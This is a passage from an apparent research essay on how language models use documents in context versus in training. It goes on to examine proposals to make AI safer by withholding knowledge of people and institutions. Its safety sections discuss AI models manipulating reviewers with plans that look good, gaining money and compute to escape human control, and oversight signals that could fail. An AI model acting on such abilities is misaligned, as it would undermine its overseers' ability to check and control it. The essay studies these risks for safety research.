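In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) found the same gap with more natural material. They wrote 75 news items about mathematics, programming, scientific discoveries, records and world events, each with five multiple-choice questions about what follows from it. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x+y) \cdot y$. The model then has to find the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is $(3+4) \cdot 4 = 28$.

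They tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes and let them reason before answering. Models with 3 billion parameters or more did well with the news in context and badly after plain fine-tuning on it, even though the team reported the best of several checkpoints from each fine-tuning run. The two smallest models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, struggled even with the news in context. Like the results for the smaller Gemini, this suggests that documents shouldn't be judged by how well a small model uses them.

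The remedy that worked best was to have the model write questions about the news and answer them, with the news in its context. The team then removed the news and fine-tuned the model on the questions and answers, using 1,024 such conversations for each item. The larger models came close to their in-context scores in mathematics and programming, but a clear gap remained in the other three subjects. Training on paraphrases of the news helped much less than training on questions about it, which suggests that varied wording isn't enough and that the model needs practice in using the fact.

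But when Park and colleagues left the news before each question and answer in the training data, the models learned almost nothing that lasted once the news was removed. This is probably because training changes the weights in proportion to the model's errors. With the news in context, the model already predicts the answer with little error, so the weights change little.

Textbooks usually define a term before applying it, so this result suggests that fine-tuning on a whole textbook may teach its applications poorly. Lampinen and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect when documents stated each fact in several ways. Splitting those documents into separate sentences improved fine-tuning, perhaps because the model then had to learn the fact from each sentence alone.

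Fine-tuning a model on a subject could also make it worse at using documents about that subject. In most of Park's training runs, the model at some point got worse at answering with the news in context while it got better at answering without it, although longer training often restored the first ability. Training on a subject therefore doesn't necessarily add to the benefit of having a document about it in context.

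### A memory trained from the Kalamang book

A third option, between putting a book in the context and putting it in the weights, is to replace the book with trained vectors. As a transformer reads, it computes two vectors for each token in every layer, a key and a value. At later tokens, it uses the keys to determine where to attend and takes information from the values. The rest of the computation gets nothing else from the document, so one can replace the document's keys and values with a smaller set and train those.

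*Cartridges* does this while keeping all the model's weights fixed. The method starts from the keys and values of the document's opening tokens, then improves them:

1. A program cuts the document into short pieces of 512 to 4,096 tokens.
2. With one piece in its context, the model writes a question or request about it and then responds. The prompts ask for summaries, uses and creative work as well as facts.
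3. Training adjusts the memory $Z$ so that the model, using $Z$ in place of the piece $c$, predicts each next token of the conversation $x$ as it would have done with the piece in view:

$$\min_Z \sum_{x,\,c} \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(F(\cdot \mid c, x_{<i}) \,\|\, F_Z(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big)$$

Here $F$ is the model's distribution over next tokens and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The training target is therefore the distribution the model itself produces when the document is in its context.

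The Kalamang book suits this test because the full version, at 484,000 tokens, is far longer than the 128,000-token window of Llama 8B. The model scored 11.0 chrF points higher on translation from Kalamang into English with the trained memory than with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in its context. That comparison favors the memory, since the ordinary prompt lacked most of the book. A better comparison is with the short version that Tanzer's team had selected by hand for translation. The model did as well with the memory as with that version in its context, although the memory was trained without any indication of which chapters mattered.

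Training the memory only to predict a document's text failed, as it did with fine-tuning. After this training on a set of financial documents, the memory reproduced the text almost perfectly but couldn't be used to answer other kinds of question. On the Kalamang book, training the memory to match the predictions the model makes with the text in context scored 33.5 chrF, while training it on the same conversations as plain text scored 24.9.

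Where the knowledge was stored also made some difference. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of trainable weights, scored 4.5 chrF points lower on Kalamang than a separate memory of about the same size. As both were made larger, LoRA also lowered the model's score on MMLU's general exam questions from 54.7% to 45.3%, while the separate memory lowered it only to 54.3%. Two memories can also be used together without further training. A model given one memory trained on Pepsi's annual report and another trained on that of the chipmaker AMD could answer questions that needed both.

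In all three remedies, a model reads a document in its context, writes out what it can do with the document, and learns from the result. The form of the training material therefore explains much of the difference between learning from a document in context and learning from it in training. A small translation model could match Gemini on Kalamang after fine-tuning on sentence pairs, probably because those pairs had the same form as the test.

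### Rules and resemblances

An earlier experiment seemed to favour knowledge stored in the weights. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, asked whether models apply a rule to a new case or compare it with known examples. Suppose a red circle and a red square are both called "dax", and a blue square is called "fep". Colour alone distinguishes the two labels, so a model that applies a simple rule will call a blue circle "fep". A model that compares examples could give it either label, because the blue circle shares its colour with the fep and its shape with one of the daxes.

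Small transformers trained from scratch on artificial data completely followed the rule behind the examples when they had learned those examples in training. When the examples were in the context instead, the models relied entirely on similarity to them. On that evidence, putting a manual in a prompt would be a poor way to teach a model rules.

A language model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule from examples in its context, while one with 1 billion relied almost entirely on resemblance to the examples. Chan and colleagues also got a small transformer to follow rules from its context by training it on problems that required this. They suggest that language itself contains enough rule-like structure to teach models to do this, though only larger models learn it. That fits the word-ending experiments by Yang, Guo and colleagues, in which a model learned to apply rules from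 its context only late in training.

The 2022 result and the later ones don't directly contradict each other, because Chan's team never tested how large language models use the same examples when trained on them. Sorting shapes is also a different task from recalling who directed a film. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues call the wider literature mixed and inconclusive and blame inconsistent experiments. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues had identified one such problem in earlier comparisons, which used models of different sizes. Lampinen's and Park's experiments avoid this problem, but they cover only a few models from 2024, none of them trained to reason at length.

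### When the document contradicts the model

So far the document and the weights have not disagreed. In practice a model may have learned one baggage limit and read another. *ClashEval* (2024) looked at cases in which either the model's own answer or the document's was right, but not both. These are percentages of cases (in the remainder, the model gave neither answer):

| | Document wrong: model follows it | Document wrong: model keeps its own answer | Document right: model follows it | Document right: model keeps its own answer |
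|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 | 5.7 |

These models rarely kept a wrong answer when given a correct document, and they often switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The first finding may be slightly too optimistic, because models are probably less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The right-hand columns may therefore contain few confident answers.

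Some items in *New News* would change an answer that a model learned in training. One reports that Andres Patel has run 100 metres in 9.50 seconds, and Usain Bolt is one of the possible answers when the model is asked who the fastest man is. The larger Qwen models generally did well on such questions when the news was in context. But news is an easy case, because a model can accept that Patel is the fastest man now and still have been right about Bolt before.

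Newer models still sometimes bring in outside knowledge, as GPT-5.1 did in the task about Ontario's lifts, but the models in *RuleWeaver*'s 2026 tests mostly kept to the text. This suggests that knowledge from training isn't the main obstacle to following a document, although it doesn't measure how models handle a direct contradiction. Such knowledge also wasn't an obvious cause of failure in the staff-handbook tests, where agents mostly found and understood the altered rules before breaking them. Many failures in CL-bench came from overlooking the document, which can happen even when nothing in it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

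A model with no belief on a subject might follow a document more faithfully. *ClashEval*'s figures suggest that this would help only slightly when the document is right, because the models kept a wrong answer in only 4% to 7% of those cases. It would matter more when the document is wrong. In 2024, Claude Opus used what it already knew to reject more than half of the wrong documents, which a model without that knowledge couldn't do.

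Having no belief about a fact is also different from having no background in the subject. Gemini had no beliefs about Daphne Barrington, who doesn't exist, and it used the text about her almost perfectly. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, its in-context score fell significantly. They suspect that models use a long context less effectively when they can't predict its contents well. Odd spellings may account for part of the drop, and the team calls for a more systematic study. Still, the result suggests unfamiliar vocabulary can hurt a model's use of context more than having no contrary belief helps it.

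None of these experiments directly tests whether a model follows a document more closely when it hasn't learned about the subject in training. A researcher could test this with O'Brien's filtered and unfiltered models by changing a finding in each abstract, asking both models about it, and counting how often each one gives the changed finding.

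## What this means for an AI trained without knowledge of economies and institutions

Proposals to make an AI safer by keeping it ignorant of people predate nearly all of these experiments. *Behaviorist genie*, a page on Arbital, a website explaining AI alignment, describes an AI whose designers keep it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved list allows. According to the page, such an AI could still be extremely good with material objects and technology, but most of the usual safety problems would remain.

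### What the proposals would withhold

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, made a fuller case for more research on safe systems that contain no models of human values, thinking or behaviour. Their main reason was that people have to check an AI's work. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city. If it knows nothing about people, a plan that looks good to reviewers probably is good. But if it knows what reviewers like, it may find a bad plan that looks good, because such plans are often easier to make than good ones.

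Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Say 30% of the AI's plans are good and reviewers approve all of those, along with one bad plan in ten. Then

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.81$$

If the AI has learned what persuades reviewers and they approve six bad plans in ten, the figure falls to 0.42, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

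Kumar and Garrabrant also worried that a bug could make a system pursue the wrong goal. Such a system can do more damage if it understands people, because it can work out what they will overlook and how to manipulate them.

Evan Hubinger's STEM AI (2020) would withhold much more. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it isn't processing anything else. The hope is that a model with no complex picture of human behaviour would be much worse at tricking people. It could still be very valuable, for example in working out how proteins fold.

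Later proposals have other targets. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposes removing texts from which a model could learn how it works internally, or how people try to detect and stop a misaligned AI. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up* proposes removing or rewriting texts that show behaviour such as deception or power-seeking. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for models that know a single field, mainly because a model that can't handle questions outside that field is less likely to give confident wrong answers to them.

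None of these proposals singles out economies and institutions, though STEM AI would know little about them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a reason to single them out, because it lists earning or seizing money and computing resources among the abilities that could help an AI escape human control. It also mentions existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. But an AI that knew nothing about payments or contracts could still steal computing power by hacking.

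### Objections and replies

Kumar and Garrabrant raised several objections themselves. It isn't obvious how to use a system well if it has no information about what people want. Even a puzzle carries some information about the person who set it, and it's hard to specify a transit system without describing the people it serves. Modelling people may also be the best way to do many jobs.

Hubinger objected to STEM AI partly because it couldn't help align later AIs, which requires thinking about people, and because it might spread powerful technology without making anyone better at controlling it. A model that only thinks about science might also build another model that isn't restricted in this way.

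Critics have since added that it is much easier to learn reasoning from people than from scratch, so a system kept away from human thinking would probably be weaker. They also doubted that the system would stay ignorant. A capable system with goals of its own might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, and it might learn about people very quickly.

Garrabrant replied that nobody would need to rely on such a system forever or make it as intelligent as possible. By 2021 he also had a different main reason for the approach. He thought overseers might one day be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but he was much less hopeful that they could tell whether its thinking about people is honest or manipulative.

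### The argument from documents

Reference documents make the worry about lasting ignorance more pressing, because a system may not need any goals of its own to lose it. Someone can just hand it a manual. The argument has four premises:

1. Most institutional knowledge exists in writing.
2. The system will receive the relevant documents.
3. Its general reasoning is good enough to apply them.
4. It has the background concepts that the documents rely on, or can learn them.

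If all of these are true, removing institutional texts from training won't stop a system from acting through institutions. They don't have to be true in every case, since an AI that could use only half the manuals it found could still do a lot.

### Getting hold of the documents

A system that does useful work will probably receive some documents about economies and institutions. τ-bench put the airline's policy in the agent's instructions because the agent needed it to serve customers properly. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) makes a design method out of this. It argues that making domain knowledge available isn't enough, and that developers should also give a system the technical, regulatory and institutional constraints of its field, in a form that suits the system. Good engineering practice therefore conflicts with withholding this knowledge.

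An operator could withhold documents about economies and institutions, for example by giving a chemistry system only chemistry papers and cutting it off from the web. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. It includes a type of claim that fits this plan, with the example that a system "cannot retrieve or deduce information outside the approved knowledge base." Filtering the training data doesn't prevent retrieval, so the operator needs access controls too. Preventing deduction is harder, because chemistry papers name their suppliers, funders and patents, and a capable system could infer something about commerce from those.

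Whether the system gets the documents therefore depends mostly on what its operator decides, or on any user once the weights are public.

### Applying them

Models can apply what they read in documents to some extent, as GPT-4o did with the airline's policy in τ-bench. The low scores on CL-bench are only partly reassuring, because an AI that fails at first can still succeed if it is able to try again. For example, it could register a company even if it needed four attempts to fill in the registry's form correctly.

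All these models had read a great deal about institutions, though, and a system trained only on science might reason about them less well. Most rules in chemistry describe what happens, while most rules in a manual concern what people may do, so breaking a purchasing rule doesn't show that the rule is false. A science-trained system would know a few rules about conduct from laboratory safety instructions and might manage well, but nobody has tested this.

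### Understanding the words

The evidence on background concepts comes from two very different cases. The filtered biology models, which kept their general science knowledge, did almost as well as unfiltered ones when given the right abstract. But talkie, which had almost no knowledge of computing, barely learned any Python.

A model trained without institutional texts would probably be closer to the biology models, because the concepts behind institutions are hard to remove. Owing, owning, promising and giving permission come up in novels, family letters and advice columns, and a child knows a fair amount about all of them before hearing of a limited company. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that developers can't easily be sure of removing every harmful text from very large datasets, and far more texts deal with institutions than with the biology of weapons.

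A stricter filter could remove more, but it could also make the system less capable. The 2023 proposal to withhold AI research predicts large safety gains with almost no loss of general ability, and Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that filtering reduced its models' harmful knowledge without otherwise degrading them, but both targets are small. A filter that removed the idea of debt would also remove most writing about people, and the resulting system would presumably be worse at understanding what its users want. STEM AI would involve a similar loss, which a commercial developer probably wouldn't accept.

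A filter that a developer could afford would probably still let a model learn what economies and institutions are. A model without these concepts might learn them from documents in its context, since people write simple introductions to money and government for children and new immigrants. But these introductions assume a reader who has grown up among other people, and nobody seems to have tried one on a model that has never read about money or government.

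### What nobody wrote down

I'd expect an experienced office worker to laugh at the claim that most institutional knowledge exists in writing. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. For example, we can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but usually can't explain how. He called such knowledge tacit.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. Other researchers had published papers about the laser, but Collins found no laboratory that had built a working one from the published information alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had one, though such contact didn't always help.

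In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins discusses why some knowledge stays out of documents. Sometimes an author could have included it but wanted to keep it secret, or didn't realise readers needed it. Other knowledge belongs to a group's shared practice and changes as the group changes, so people learn it by taking part. Collins thought this collective knowledge was the hardest for machines to acquire.

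Office practice often differs from the written rules. There may be a form that nobody has filled in for years, or a deadline that everyone treats as a week later than it is. Getting things done also depends heavily on predicting how a particular colleague or customer will respond. A newcomer also has to know which document to look for, and someone who has never heard of export licences won't search for the rules about them. The low pass rates on DAYJOB's tax assignments are consistent with this.

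Still, language models can learn tacit knowledge from examples. They learned to write natural English this way, without anyone giving them a set of rules. An archive of emails, old orders and complaints shows what people did, including where they ignored the manual. Example sentences helped more than grammatical explanations with Kalamang, and a folder of old orders might likewise be more useful than the purchasing rules.

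Such records have gaps, because people often settle awkward matters by phone. Models also did fairly badly on CL-bench's observational data. The more important difference may be that the laser-builders could visit someone and ask questions, though an AI that can talk to staff could ask questions too.

### A chemistry assistant with a purchasing manual

In this invented example, a university laboratory uses an AI assistant whose developers trained it on chemistry and filtered out texts about institutions. Someone gives it the university's 40-page purchasing manual and asks it to buy three bottles of a solvent at €640 each.

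According to page 6 of the manual, the laboratory manager can approve orders of up to €2,000, and the head of department has to approve anything larger. Three bottles cost €1,920, but a rule on page 31 applies the limit to the total including delivery, which costs €110 for flammable liquids. The total is therefore €2,030, so the head of department has to approve the order. A rule on page 11 forbids splitting an order to stay under the limit.

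A current model could do this if it didn't overlook page 31. It could then choose a supplier from the approved list, fill in the form, request the signature and send the order. This takes very little understanding of universities. For the form, the model only needs to know that the head of department is the person named on page 4. The manual doesn't explain the term "cost centre", but a few old orders would show which number goes in that box.

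Then the university pays the invoice five weeks late. The manual requires payment within 30 days but doesn't cover how suppliers respond to late payment. A large company might send an automatic reminder and keep delivering. A small supplier short of cash might refuse the next order, or its owner might ring the laboratory manager, who apologises and gets the accounts office to pay that afternoon. An experienced buyer could guess which of these was likely, but the assistant might not even realise that the delay could be a problem.

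If three years of correspondence showed that this supplier had twice sent reminders after 40 days and once stopped deliveries after 60, the assistant could make a decent prediction. It would have much less basis for predicting how the supplier would treat a customer the supplier had never heard of, such as an AI acting on its own account.

The order also goes through because the university has a name, a budget and a bank account. With the manual, the assistant can act through one institution, where people sign for the larger purchases. To set up a company, it would need different documents and would have to know that they exist. Unfortunately, the manual also mentions invoices, tax numbers, framework contracts and bank transfers, and the assistant could search for any of these terms to find out about those documents.

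### What withholding could still achieve

Withholding knowledge of institutions from training would still delay when the system learns about them. Until someone supplies a document or the system finds one, it can't easily make plans that depend on institutions. This delay is an advantage if the main worry is what a system might plan before anyone has noticed a problem.

The operator can also read what it supplies. A person can read a 40-page manual in an afternoon, but nobody can read hundreds of billions of tokens of training text or look through the weights for what the model learned from them. The operator could log every document, cut the chapter on bank transfers, and remove the manual once the order has gone out. Garrabrant's point about oversight also applies, since queries about company registration stand out when they come from a chemistry system but not when they come from a general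 assistant.

These advantages weaken as the system does more ordinary work. Once the assistant has a good reason to think about suppliers and payments, such thoughts are no longer a warning sign. If it searches the web by itself, there may be a complete log of what it read that nobody has time to review. The assistant may also retain the knowledge after it no longer has the manual. If it keeps notes between tasks, it can write down what it learned, and a developer who later fine-tunes it on its own transcripts could move some of that into the weights. Even a careful reader of the manual can't see everything the system might infer from it.

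Ignorance also has dangers. An assistant that had never read about fraud might pay a fake invoice that matched the format in the manual. The *ClashEval* results give some reason to expect this.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have trained a model without institutional texts and then tested it with and without manuals. The work of O'Brien and colleagues is a good pattern to follow. They count their filter as successful if the model knows much less about the unwanted subject and about as much as before about everything else. The number of filtering stages can vary with the data.

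The filter itself would be harder to build here. A list of technical terms worked for specialised biology, but a word such as "bond" may belong to finance or to chemistry, and "order" and "interest" are everywhere. A classifier would have to read far more of the text, or filter it token by token. The experiment could then go like this:

1. Pretrain three models of the same design on the same amount of text. One trains on everything. Another goes without texts about firms, markets, law and government. The third is a control that loses an equal amount of text on other subjects, since any large cut might make a model worse at using documents.
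2. Train all three to follow instructions, with no institutional examples.
3. Test them closed-book, to check that the filter worked and that general ability survived.
4. Test them again with the manual of an invented organisation. Repeat this with an introduction to the basic concepts added, then with past records added, and finally with an irrelevant document of the same length.

The tasks should cover more than finding a stated fact. These are based on the purchasing example:

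| Task | What it tests |
|---|---|
| State the approval limit | Look-up |
| Decide who approves an order for €2,030 | Applying rules to a new case |
| Complete the order in a simulated office | Carrying out a whole procedure |
| Choose the relevant documents from a library of 500 | Knowing what to look for |
| Predict what a supplier does after five weeks without payment | Unwritten practice |

The last task would need real records from real firms, with names changed, because an invented supplier has no true reaction to predict.

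The substitution measure from the first section could then give a separate figure for each task. The figure for look-up would very likely exceed 100%, as it seems to have done in biology. The results for choosing documents and predicting reactions are much less certain, and they matter more to a developer deciding whether withholding is worthwhile. If the added introduction raised scores a lot, missing concepts were the obstacle, and a few pages written for children could undo much of the filtering.

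Such models would need to be larger than O'Brien's and have much longer context windows, since a 40-page manual is roughly 25,000 tokens. Otherwise, researchers could easily mistake a small model's trouble with long documents for evidence that withholding knowledge works.
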